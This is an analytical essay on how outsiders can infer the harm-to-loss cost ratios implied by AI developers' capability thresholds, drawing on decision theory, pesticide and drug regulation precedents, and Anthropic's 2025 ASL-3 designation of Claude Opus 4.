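# Inferring the cost ratios implied by AI developers' capability thresholds

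## How a decision cutoff translates into a ratio of costs

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish policies on dangerous abilities, usually called safety frameworks. In these they describe abilities that will require stronger safeguards once a model has them. Each description is a capability threshold. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests it and decides whether it has crossed one.

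Suppose a developer has finished testing a model and must decide whether to restrict it. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Restricting the model would cost money, delay the release and hinder legitimate researchers, while leaving it unrestricted might contribute to a catastrophe.

Whether to restrict a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous depends on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to restrict a harmless model. If it is nine times worse, restricting the model and leaving it unrestricted are equally good choices at 10%. Anyone who knows this ratio can work out the probability at which to act. An outsider who knows the probability at which a developer acts can also work out the ratio that would make the action rational, though the developer may never have thought in terms of this inferred ratio.

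### Deriving the cutoff

A designation here means a decision to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold. The developer may or may not designate the model, and the model may or may not have the capability, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model has the capability | Model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer designates | Correct: 0 | False positive: loss L |
| Developer does not designate | False negative: harm H | Correct: 0 |

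Correct outcomes count as zero because each column measures only the cost of choosing wrongly. L covers the delay, safeguards, refused requests and forgone benefits that result from a false positive. H is the extra expected harm from a false negative, minus what the safeguards would have cost, because the developer would have incurred that cost if it had chosen correctly.

Let p be the developer's probability that the model has the capability. Designating then costs (1 − p)L on average, and not designating costs pH. Designation is the cheaper choice when

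pH > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(L + H).

The right-hand side is the cutoff probability, p*. Write K for the harm-to-loss ratio H/L, and it becomes

p* = 1/(1 + K), and therefore K = (1 − p*)/p*.

With L at $100 million and H at $900 million, K is 9 and the cutoff is 10%. At that probability, a designation costs $90 million on average (0.9 × $100 million), and so does a failure to designate (0.1 × $900 million).

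| Cutoff probability (p*) | Harm-to-loss ratio (K) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

The ratio climbs steeply at the bottom of the table, from 99 at a cutoff of 1% to 999 at 0.1%. People find small probabilities the hardest to tell apart, so an outsider may not be able to tell which of these ratios applies to a developer. A single decision also gives only a bound on the ratio. A developer that designates at 10% has a cutoff of 10% or lower, so its K is at least 9, while one that declines to designate at 10% has a K of at most 9.

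Medicine has long used the same rule to decide when to treat, and weather forecasters use it to advise people such as fruit growers on when frost is likely enough to justify paying for protection. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a team at Facebook, illustrates the rule with a doctor deciding which patients should get chemotherapy. The doctor judges an untreated cancer to be four times as bad as needless treatment, so the cutoff is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Of four groups of patients, with cancer risks of 10%, 16%, 25% and 50%, the doctor treats the last two.

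The team then reverses the calculation for systems whose designers never chose a ratio, and calls the result an implied tradeoff. Someone who watches the doctor treat the 25% group and leave the 16% group untreated knows only that the cutoff lies between one in six and one in four, so the ratio is between 3 and 5. This range is narrow because the doctor's patients fall into closely spaced risk groups. An AI developer makes a handful of designations, usually without publishing a probability for any of them, so the range for its ratio will be much wider.

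Bakalar and colleagues make two further points that also apply to AI developers. First, the cutoff does not depend on how common the condition is. A developer that thinks dangerous models are rare should start from a lower p, but its p* should stay the same, because p* depends only on costs. Since p reflects the developer's prior beliefs as well as its test results, an outsider has to guess at it, and the inference to K is only as good as that guess. Second, an implied ratio can come from a mistake. A doctor who consistently overestimates men's risk of cancer will treat men too readily, and will seem to think a missed cancer is worse in a man than in a woman.

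### Safeguards that cost money and only partly work

It is easier to start from what the safeguards cost and how much damage they prevent than to put numbers on H and L directly.

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, sets out the simplest version, borrowed from the psychologists Haselton and Nettle. A walker sees the grass move and suspects a snake. A detour costs the same whether or not the snake is there, while crossing costs nothing extra unless it is. The walker should take the detour when the probability of a snake exceeds the cost of the detour divided by the cost of a bite. (De Lara subtracts the cost of an uneventful crossing from both, which makes no difference if that cost is zero.)

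A detour removes the whole risk. AI safeguards don't, so the formula needs another term. Let c be what the safeguards cost, D the damage to expect if the model has the capability and goes out without them, and e the share of that damage that they remove. The safeguards are worth having when p × e × D is greater than c, so

p* = c/(eD).

A false positive wastes the cost of the safeguards, c, so L = c. A false negative allows the damage they would have prevented, eD, but saves their cost, so H = eD − c. Substituting these into the earlier formula, L/(L + H), gives c/(eD).

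Take a model which, if it has the capability, brings a 1% chance of a $200 billion event. D is then $2 billion. Safeguards that halve the risk prevent $1 billion of expected damage, and if they cost $100 million, the cutoff is 10% and K is 9. These inputs are invented for the example, and it matters a good deal which of them one gets wrong:

| Assumption changed | Cutoff probability (p*) | Harm-to-loss ratio (K) |
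|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9 |
| Chance of the event is 10%, not 1% | 1% | 99 |
| Safeguards remove a tenth of the damage, not half | 50% | 1 |
| Safeguards cost $1 billion, not $100 million | 100% | 0 |

In the last row, the safeguards cost as much as the harm they prevent, so even a developer that was certain of the danger would gain nothing by adding them. The row above it is especially relevant to interpreting real decisions. A low K can mean that the developer considers the harm small or that it expects its safeguards to fail to prevent much of it, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

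Developers sometimes publish part of c. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity itself. This estimate leaves out the cost of delay, which may well be larger for a company racing to release its models.

The formula allows for two choices, but a developer usually has a third, which is to find out more. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lets an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation. Further testing takes time but can move p well away from the cutoff in either direction. De Lara shows that when learning is possible, a rational walker who doesn't know how common snakes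 are may start by crossing the grass, then become permanently cautious after a bad enough run of bites. The walker can learn this way because the bites in the example are painful but not lethal. A developer cannot sensibly learn the frequency of catastrophes by experiencing them, so it has to learn from tests before release.

### Definition, designation and release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, describes safety frameworks as processes for identifying, evaluating and mitigating severe risks, built around thresholds that the developer sets in advance. A developer could define those thresholds by risk, stating a size of harm and its highest acceptable probability, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Published risk thresholds would leave much less to infer about developers'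 cost ratios. But AI lacks aviation's records of past failures, and the Forum found that most developers had based their thresholds on capabilities, which are easier to measure.

These frameworks began as voluntary policies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that address them. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies its fullest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models on more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a framework. They must describe how they define and assess thresholds, apply mitigations, and review both when deciding to deploy, but the law sets no probability for any of these steps.

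A framework has at least three thresholds, and a developer can move any of them without moving the others.

One is the definition of the capability. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. These definitions describe what a model can do and don't include a probability.

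The cutoff p* is the probability at which the developer designates a model as having crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe it in words rather than as a number. OpenAI bases designation on test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It sets test scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but a score is only evidence about p, and someone still has to decide how high p must be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, comes closer to giving a cutoff. It reports that OpenAI has sometimes treated models as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI used the same language in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. A rule-out standard,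 under which safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the capability is absent, clearly points to a low cutoff. But the wording leaves unclear whether "cannot rule out" means a cutoff of 5%, which gives a K of 19, or 1%, which gives a K of 99.

The last of these is the residual risk at which the developer is willing to release the model, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In the worked example, a model at the 10% cutoff carries $200 million of expected damage without safeguards and $100 million with them. K doesn't determine whether the remaining $100 million is acceptable, because that depends on how much the release is worth.

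Mixing up these lines leads to wrong inferences. Suppose a developer narrows its definition from helping novices make known weapons to helping experts make new ones. The new definition describes something far more destructive, so H goes up, and K goes up too unless L has risen as much. But fewer models will qualify, so designations become rarer, and an observer who counts them might wrongly conclude that the developer now worries less about missing a danger.

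The ratio can also differ between levels of the same framework. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model it designates High. For a Critical model, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Compared with the High level, a mistaken Critical designation is therefore far more expensive, and a missed Critical capability is far more harmful. If H and L both grow tenfold, the cutoff does not change, so the more alarming label does not necessarily have the lower cutoff.

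### How bad an event each framework has in view

H depends on the size of the event that the developer is trying to prevent, and here the documents differ enormously.

In its main framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company set the bar high so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention. This definition is from the April 2025 text, which OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

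Anthropic gives no general figure. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. For one threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, it specifies events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions.

SB 53 sets a much lower bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI uses nearly the same figures in the framework it wrote for legal compliance, so it now has two definitions of serious harm whose dollar thresholds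 differ by a factor of more than 100.

Deaths don't convert neatly into dollars either. Dividing SB 53's dollar figure by its casualty figure gives $20 million per person killed or injured. The same division for OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives between about $20 million and $450 million, depending on how one reads "thousands" and "hundreds of billions". Neither the legislature nor OpenAI committed to an exchange rate by joining the two harms with "or", but an outsider who wants H in dollars has to pick one.

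The size of the event has a large effect on the cutoff. The table below changes only that size and keeps the other assumptions of the worked example (a 1% chance of the event, safeguards that halve that chance, and a cost of $100 million). The $10 trillion figure for a pandemic is an assumption.

| Event in view | Loss assumed | Cutoff probability (p*) | Harm-to-loss ratio (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
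| SB 53's minimum | $1 billion | None: safeguards cost more than they prevent | None |
| OpenAI's severe harm | $200 billion | 10% | 9 |
| Comparable to COVID-19 | $10 trillion | 0.2% | 499 |

The 1% chance used in every row is probably too low for the first, since smaller disasters are presumably more likely and could happen more than once. If a model with the capability were certain to cause one $1 billion incident, the cutoff would be 20% and K would be 4. The table also includes the whole loss, whoever suffers it. If a developer counted only the losses it would bear itself, and safeguards cost the same, it would get a smaller H and a higher cutoff.

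## What can be recovered from a threshold, and what cannot

Most of the error in an outsider's estimate of K comes from having to guess what the developer believed.

### What one or two decisions show

A single decision only bounds the ratio, and the bound depends on the developer's belief p at the time:

Designates at p: K ≥ (1 − p)/p

Declines at p: K ≤ (1 − p)/p

A designation gives a lower bound on K, and a refusal to designate gives an upper bound. Many of these bounds are useless. Designating when p is 90% shows only that K is at least 0.11, which nobody would have doubted, and declining when p is 0.1% shows only that K is at most 999. The informative decisions are designations at low probabilities and refusals at high ones, but these are also the decisions where the developer and its critics are most likely to disagree about p.

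Two decisions can bound the ratio from both sides. Suppose a developer designates one model at 20% and declines to designate another at 2%. The first decision implies that K is at least 4, and the second that it is at most 49. Together they give no reason to favour one part of that range over another. A third decision at 7% would narrow the range to between about 13 and 49 if the developer designated the model, and to between 4 and about 13 if it didn't.

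The bracket only works if K was the same for both decisions, so they have to concern the same capability threshold, with roughly the same costs of getting it wrong. A designation in biology and a refusal in cybersecurity don't bracket K, because both H and L may differ. Combining decisions made a year apart is also risky if the developer's revenue has grown tenfold in between, since a month's delay costs it far more by the second decision.

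Sometimes no single cost ratio fits a developer's decisions, and this is one of the few available checks on the inference. If the developer designated at 2% and declined at 20%, K would have to be both at least 49 and at most 4. Either the costs changed between the two decisions or the outsider has misjudged the developer's beliefs.

Uncertainty about p widens the bracket quickly. If the outsider's 20% could be anything from 5% to 40%, and the 2% anything from 0.5% to 5%, then the floor is somewhere between 1.5 and 19, and the ceiling somewhere between 19 and 199. A bracket that holds across all these possible beliefs has to run from 1.5 to 199, which is a factor of more than 130, compared with 12 for the original.

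### The belief a developer starts with

Test results shift the developer's prior, the probability of danger it assigned before testing. The size of the shift depends on how much more likely the results would be from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. If they are three times as likely, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of danger by three.

Suppose a firm designates a model as soon as its test evidence favours danger by 3 to 1. At that point the odds of danger are 3 × prior/(1 − prior), and K is the inverse of those odds:

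K = (1 − prior)/(3 × prior)

| Prior probability of danger | Probability at which the firm designates | Harm-to-loss ratio (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 25% | 3 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 33 |

The firm follows the same written rule in every row. It behaves as if a needless restriction were three times as bad as a missed danger if its prior is 50%, and as if a missed danger were 33 times as bad as a needless restriction if its prior is 1%. An outsider who knows exactly how much evidence the firm requires can calculate the product of K and the prior odds, which here is one third, but needs other information to work out either one.

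The previous model's results, staff forecasts and outside evaluations can all inform the prior. None of them is likely to determine it to within a factor of two or three, and K will be off by about the same factor as the prior odds.

A developer's prior also changes as each generation of models becomes more capable. It may think danger 10% likely before testing one model and 50% likely before testing its successor. If it keeps the 3-to-1 rule, its implied ratio K drops from 3 to 0.33, even though the framework has not changed. To keep K at 3, it would have to designate the successor unless the tests favoured safety by more than 3 to 1, which is close to a rule-out standard. A developer that switches to ruling danger out as its models approach a threshold may therefore be no more cautious than before.

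### Turning words into probabilities

When developers describe their beliefs at all, they mostly use phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "very unlikely". Psychologists have been asking people to put numbers on such phrases for more than half a century. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled several of these studies into a table of 115 expressions to benchmark how language models use them. On average, people put "unlikely" at 19.8%, "very unlikely" at 11.6% and "can't rule out entirely" at 36.5%.

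That last figure, 36.5%, seems a poor guide to safety documents. A developer with that cutoff would have a K of 1.7, meaning it considered missing a catastrophic capability less than twice as bad as restricting a harmless model. The average also rests on only 27 ratings, compared with 1,304 for "very unlikely". Ordinary speakers usually say they can't rule something out only when they half expect it, but a safety team may write the same words because its tests were too weak to exclude a 1% chance.

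Some research supports a lower reading. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) gave people a bell-shaped range of outcomes and asked which ones a phrase brought to mind. People tended to match "possible" with the highest outcomes, which are improbable. Ulmer and colleagues note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, that people attach lower probabilities to the same phrase when the event is rarer. A capability that no previous model has had is presumably a rare event. Neither finding comes from safety reports, so they make a low reading more plausible but don't show how low it should be.

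Averages can mislead here too. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that people use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that readers of "possible" split into two groups, one giving numbers near zero and the other near 50%. An average of around 40% then describes hardly anyone. "Cannot rule out" is another way of saying "possible", and it may well divide readers in the same way. Readers who took it to mean about 50% would infer a K of about 1, and a reader who took it to mean 2% would infer 49.

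Petridis and colleagues report earlier findings that people translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones. The probabilities people give to opposite phrases also don't add up to 100%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), Lichtenstein and Newman had 188 people rate 41 phrases, and got 79% for "quite likely" but 11% for "quite unlikely". So a developer that calls danger "quite unlikely" appears to hold a p of 11%, and one that calls safety "quite likely" appears to hold a p of 21%, although the two could easily hold the same belief. If both decline to designate, the ceiling on K is about 8 for the first and about 4 for the second.

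Using a language model for the translation introduces another bias. When Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities, which imply lower values of K. For example, the models put "possible" at about 51%, against a human average of about 37%.

US intelligence agencies address the problem by officially assigning numerical ranges to such phrases. Their analytic standard defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, which corresponds to a K between 4 and 19. Readers don't necessarily adopt these definitions. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) reports an online experiment with 924 participants, whose interpretations matched the official ranges only 32% of the time on average when the text gave no numbers. Printing the range in brackets after each phrase raised agreement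 to 66%, and none of the other formats helped much.

| Phrase and reading | Probability | K at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Can't rule out entirely", average reader | 36.5% | 1.7 |
| "Unlikely", average reader | 19.8% | 4.1 |
| "Very unlikely", average reader | 11.6% | 7.6 |
| "Very unlikely", US intelligence standard | 5% to 20% | 4 to 19 |
| "Cannot rule out", read as a 5% chance | 5% | 19 |
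| "Cannot rule out", read as a 1% chance | 1% | 99 |

"Cannot rule out" can defensibly mean a probability anywhere from about 1% to 37%, which corresponds to K from 99 down to 1.7. When a developer uses the phrase to explain a single designation, it describes p, so K is *at least* the number in the table, and we can safely conclude only that K is at least about 1.7. If a developer instead promises in its framework to designate every model for which it cannot rule out danger, the phrase describes p* itself, so K equals the number in the table and could be anywhere from 1.7 to 99. An outsider may have good reasons to prefer the upper part of that range, but the phrase itself doesn't provide them.

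### What else can look like a high or low ratio

Even when p is known, the K inferred from a decision can be misleading if the developer was solving a different problem from the one in the formula.

Waiting for evidence is probably the most common case. Suppose again that a developer has H at $900 million and L at $100 million, so K is 9, and that it thinks the danger is 5% likely. If its only choices were to restrict the model or leave it unrestricted, it should leave it unrestricted, at an expected cost of $45 million rather than $95 million. But if it can restrict the model for a month while it runs a test that will show whether the danger is real, and this costs only $10 million, it should do that instead. An outsider who sees a restriction at 5% will infer a K of at least 19, more than double the true figure. On these numbers the month's restriction is the best choice at any probability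 between about 1% and 90%, so the overestimate could be much bigger at lower probabilities.

The opposite can also happen. A developer that is keeping a model in-house may decline to designate at 30% because little can go wrong before release and more results are due. Treating that choice as a final decision would imply that K is at most 2.3.

The quality of the tests matters because outsiders tend to see a model's score but not how strongly that score indicates danger. Suppose the prior is 10% and the model gets an alarming result. If dangerous models are ten times as likely as harmless ones to get that result, p rises to 53%, and a developer that still declines to designate the model has a K below 1. If they are only twice as likely to get it, p rises to 18%, and K could be as high as 4.5. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the test's error rates, which testers can measure only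 on models whose abilities they already know. They have few, if any, models known to be capable of catastrophe.

Safeguards of unknown effect limit what even a correct K can reveal. The earlier formula for safeguards rearranges to

D = (K + 1) × c/e

where c is their cost and e the share of the damage D that they remove. With a K of 9 and safeguards that cost $100 million, D is $2 billion if the developer expects them to remove half the damage, and $10 billion if it expects them to remove a tenth. An outsider could have K exactly right and still be wrong by a factor of five about how much harm the developer fears.

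A legal constraint can also be mistaken for a cost ratio. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper studied US Environmental Protection Agency decisions under three statutes, two of which require the agency to weigh costs against benefits and one of which forbids it. Costs and benefits helped to explain the decisions under all three, but the implied value of preventing a case of cancer varied widely. They also found that a 1987 court ruling effectively curtailed the balancing. In a comparison of decisions before and after the ruling, the agency's values would appear to change because the law had changed.

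AI developers face a milder version of this. SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks binding, so a developer's own framework may require it to designate a model at a probability it would otherwise consider too low. Fear of bad publicity has a similar effect. A developer that expects a scandal if it misses a danger, but no credit for a smooth release, will act as if K were high even if it thinks the physical harm would probably be small.

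Finally, the developer may not be minimising expected cost. A well-known alternative is to choose the option whose worst case is less bad, whatever the probabilities. A developer that followed this rule would designate whenever H exceeded L and the danger was possible. If H were twice L, a cost-minimiser would stop designating when the probability of danger fell below 33%, but this developer would still designate at 0.1%. An outsider who assumed it was minimising expected cost would infer a K of at least 999 when the real ratio was 2.

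### What a revision can change

Developers often revise their frameworks. A revision can reflect a change in the definition of the capability, in the developer's belief about whether models have it, or in the cost ratio. Any of these changes can produce the same behaviour, so a revision alone doesn't show that a developer cares more or less about safety.

Suppose a developer puts the probability of danger from a model at 10% and designates the model in spring. The developer rewrites its framework over the summer and declines to designate a very similar model in autumn.

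| What changed | Belief in spring | Belief in autumn | What the decisions imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 10% under the old wording | 2% under the new, narrower wording | K could have been 19 throughout |
| Belief | 10% | 2%, after better tests | K could have been 19 throughout |
| Ratio | 10% | 10% | K went from at least 9 to at most 9 |

(The row for the definition assumes that the narrower capability is no more harmful than the old one.)

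The definition is the easiest of these to check, because both texts are public and the outsider can apply the old wording to the new model. If the developer would also have declined under the old wording, the rewrite doesn't explain the decision. A change in belief should leave some evidence, such as new test results, an outside evaluation or a published forecast. Evidence from before the revision counts for more than reasons the developer gave afterwards. A change in the ratio leaves no evidence of its own, so the outsider has to infer it by elimination, and any mistake about the definition or the belief will appear as a spurious change in K.

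Even a real change in K may have little to do with the developer's values. In the earlier example of safeguards that halve the risk, K was 9. If a rival is about to release a competing model and delay doubles the cost of the safeguards to $200 million, K falls to 4, even though the developer considers a catastrophe just as bad as before. Cheaper safeguards would likewise raise K and make the developer look more conscientious, even if its values had not changed.

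### Pesticides, drugs and official forecasts

Economists have inferred values from other institutions' decisions for decades. Their results are fragile, even though they generally had much better data than anyone has on AI developers.

The closest precedent is *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992), which examined the EPA's decisions on 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals and that farmers used on food crops. The agency decided crop by crop, and cancelled the pesticide's registration in 96 of 245 decisions between 1975 and 1989. The law required it to weigh the risks against the economic benefits. Cropper and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the chance of cancellation rose with the cancer risk and fell with the losses a ban would cause farmers. The weight on cancer risk divided by the weight on farmers' losses gives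 an implied price for each case of cancer avoided.

In 1986 dollars, the price was about $35 million per case for workers who applied the pesticides and about $60,000 per case for people who ate the food.

Both numbers are less certain than they look. Three versions of the model gave between $32 million and $39 million for the workers, with standard errors of $14 million to $21 million. A conventional 95% interval for the $35 million figure runs from slightly below zero to about $74 million. The estimate for workers also depends on how many were exposed, which the EPA seldom reported. Cropper and colleagues assumed 10,000, although they put the real number at a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 1,000 workers, the same coefficients give $355 million per case. The EPA had also estimated the workers' cancer risk for only 129 of the 245 uses, and the farmers' losses in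 dollars for only 167.

The gap between workers and consumers shows how a belief can be mistaken for a value. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about workers because each one faced a larger risk and was easier to identify, but also that officials may have discounted the estimates for consumers, which everyone in the field knew to be too high. The estimates assumed that farmers used the pesticide on every acre of a crop and that residues were always at the legal maximum. If officials privately divided those risks by 100, the same decisions would imply a price of $6 million per consumer case.

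The team had enough cases to test some of the alternative explanations. Some researchers had argued that regulators always ban a substance above a certain level of risk, never ban one below some lower level, and weigh costs only in between. Adding such limits to the model didn't significantly improve its fit. Lobbying did affect decisions, since comments from environmental groups made cancellation more likely and comments from growers made it less likely, but neither changed the implied price by much.

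Because the EPA published its estimates of risk and benefit, Cropper and colleagues could use the same figures the officials had seen, errors included. They also had well over a hundred decisions in one direction and almost a hundred in the other. An outsider studying AI developers has no comparable data.

Drug approval has an explicit numerical standard, which the pesticide study lacked. US regulators conventionally require a trial design that gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of approval. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that limit should be for 25 diseases to minimise the expected harm to patients from both approving drugs that don't work and rejecting ones that do. For pancreatic cancer they got 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer they got 1.2% to 1.5%, which makes the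 standard too lenient for that disease.

They could do this because they had an independent measure of harm. The working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), scores the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, using national data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment, which represented the harm of taking a useless drug, scored 0.07.

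The working paper also runs the calculation backwards, and asks what costs would make the 2.5% standard optimal. If a drug is as likely as not to work, the answer is

cost of rejecting a good drug / cost of approving a bad one = exp[(z_β² − z_α²)/2]

Here z_α is 1.96, the normal score for the 2.5% error rate, and z_β is the score for the trial's chance of missing a drug that works. If that chance is 15%, z_β is 1.04 and the ratio is 0.25. Regulators would then seem to think rejecting a good drug is a quarter as bad as approving a useless one. That ratio fits a disease with a severity of 0.02, much milder than any of the 25.

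But the answer depends on the size of the trial. With a 20% chance of missing a good drug, the formula gives 0.21, and with a 5% chance it gives 0.57. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that the harm a mistake does to patients shouldn't depend on how many people enrolled in the trial. This suggests that the standard doesn't reflect a cost ratio. They report that the usual error limits came to medicine from other industries, chiefly manufacturing, where a wrong decision has quite different consequences. An AI developer might likewise have copied a cutoff from another firm's framework, and an outsider could still calculate a K from it.

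As with AI, the inferred cost ratio depends on the prior, because the formula recovers only the cost ratio multiplied by the odds that the drug works. If one candidate in ten works, instead of one in two, the ratio rises from 0.25 to 2.25. The same standard then makes regulators seem to think that rejecting a good drug is more than twice as bad as approving a useless one, which reverses their apparent bias. Montazerhodjat and Lo found their own results very sensitive to the prior. Raising the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% moved the optimal limit from 27.9% to 51.2%.

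Drug researchers can look up how often past candidates worked, and a trial's design fixes its error rates in advance. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities have no such track record, and no database of past disasters shows how severe the harm would be.

Studies of forecasting avoid the need to know the decision-maker's belief by comparing a long run of forecasts with what happened. For example, a finance ministry might consider overestimating revenue four times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount. If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, the ministry should forecast low enough that revenue beats the forecast 80% of the time. An economist who observes that 80% can work back to the ratio of 4.

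But an incompetent forecaster might also be too low 80% of the time. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that the standard tests of whether forecasters are rational become unreliable if errors in one direction are even slightly costlier than errors in the other. The tests have little power to tell an irrational forecaster from a rational one with lopsided costs. The paper developed methods that estimate the costs and test for rationality together. It applied them to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries and found that allowing for lopsided costs could significantly change the conclusion about whether the forecasts were rational.

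The same idea works for yes-or-no decisions. Bakalar and colleagues look at the cases that a system places right at its threshold and estimate p* as the share that turn out to be true positives. K then follows from p*. For human reviewers, whose thresholds nobody can observe, they use signal detection theory, a method from psychology that infers the threshold from the pattern of hits and false alarms. Both methods need someone to establish the right answer afterwards.

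For AI, this would mean going back to models that were close to a threshold, testing them with better methods than the developer had at the time, and counting how many had the capability. Outside evaluators could do some of this with models whose weights are public, but they would need the developer's cooperation for the rest. Even then, they would be estimating a percentage from perhaps half a dozen models. Waiting for real-world harm could not replace this testing. If a designated model never contributes to a disaster, it may have lacked the capability, its safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it.

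## Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with stronger safeguards against biological weapons than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was still determining whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that would require these safeguards, and that it might remove them if the model had not.

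The safeguards are part of what Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which involves training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds software that blocks dangerous answers even when a user has tricked the model into giving them, and enough security to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most other non-government attackers.

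As in Anthropic's 2026 policy, the threshold concerned help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. It covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones, though Anthropic's own tests dealt only with biology. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the Anthropic framework then in force, required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and a designated officer decided whether the evidence met this rule-out standard.

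### What the tests showed

The most direct evidence came from an experiment described in the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time under ASL-2.

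| Group | Average score | Score relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic calls the last column uplift. It had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. It reached this conclusion even though every participant's plan contained critical failures and it regards a written plan as a much weaker test than a real attempt.

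According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers with a trial of this kind. But the groups were so small that the result is very imprecise. If each score could lie anywhere within its margin, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 was between 1.3 and 6.3, a range that overlaps both of Anthropic's bands.

The trial allows a rough estimate of p if we assume that it was the only evidence, that its errors follow a bell curve, and that a model has the dangerous capability when its true uplift exceeds 2.8. The estimate depends on whether the margins are standard errors or the spread of scores among participants.

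| Reading of the margins | Probability for Claude Opus 4 | Probability for Claude Sonnet 4 | Range for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard errors | 43% | 23% | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Spread among nine participants | 29% | 1.4% | 2.4 to about 70 |

Anthropic designated only Claude Opus 4, so the two decisions give a lower and an upper bound on K. The lower bound is sensitive to the uplift at which a model becomes dangerous. If a model is dangerous only above an uplift of 5, the probability that Claude Opus 4 is dangerous drops to 17% on the first reading and 0.3% on the second, which raises the lower bound to 4.7 and about 400, respectively. Neither table row is a good estimate of what Anthropic believed, since it also had other tests.

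Some of those tests were more worrying than the trial. Anthropic had AI agents work through two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would count towards ruling the danger out, and a score above 80% towards confirming it. Claude Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%, so neither of its scores counted towards ruling the danger out. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, however, both models beat the experts on only 17, below the 27 that Anthropic had set as the level of concern.

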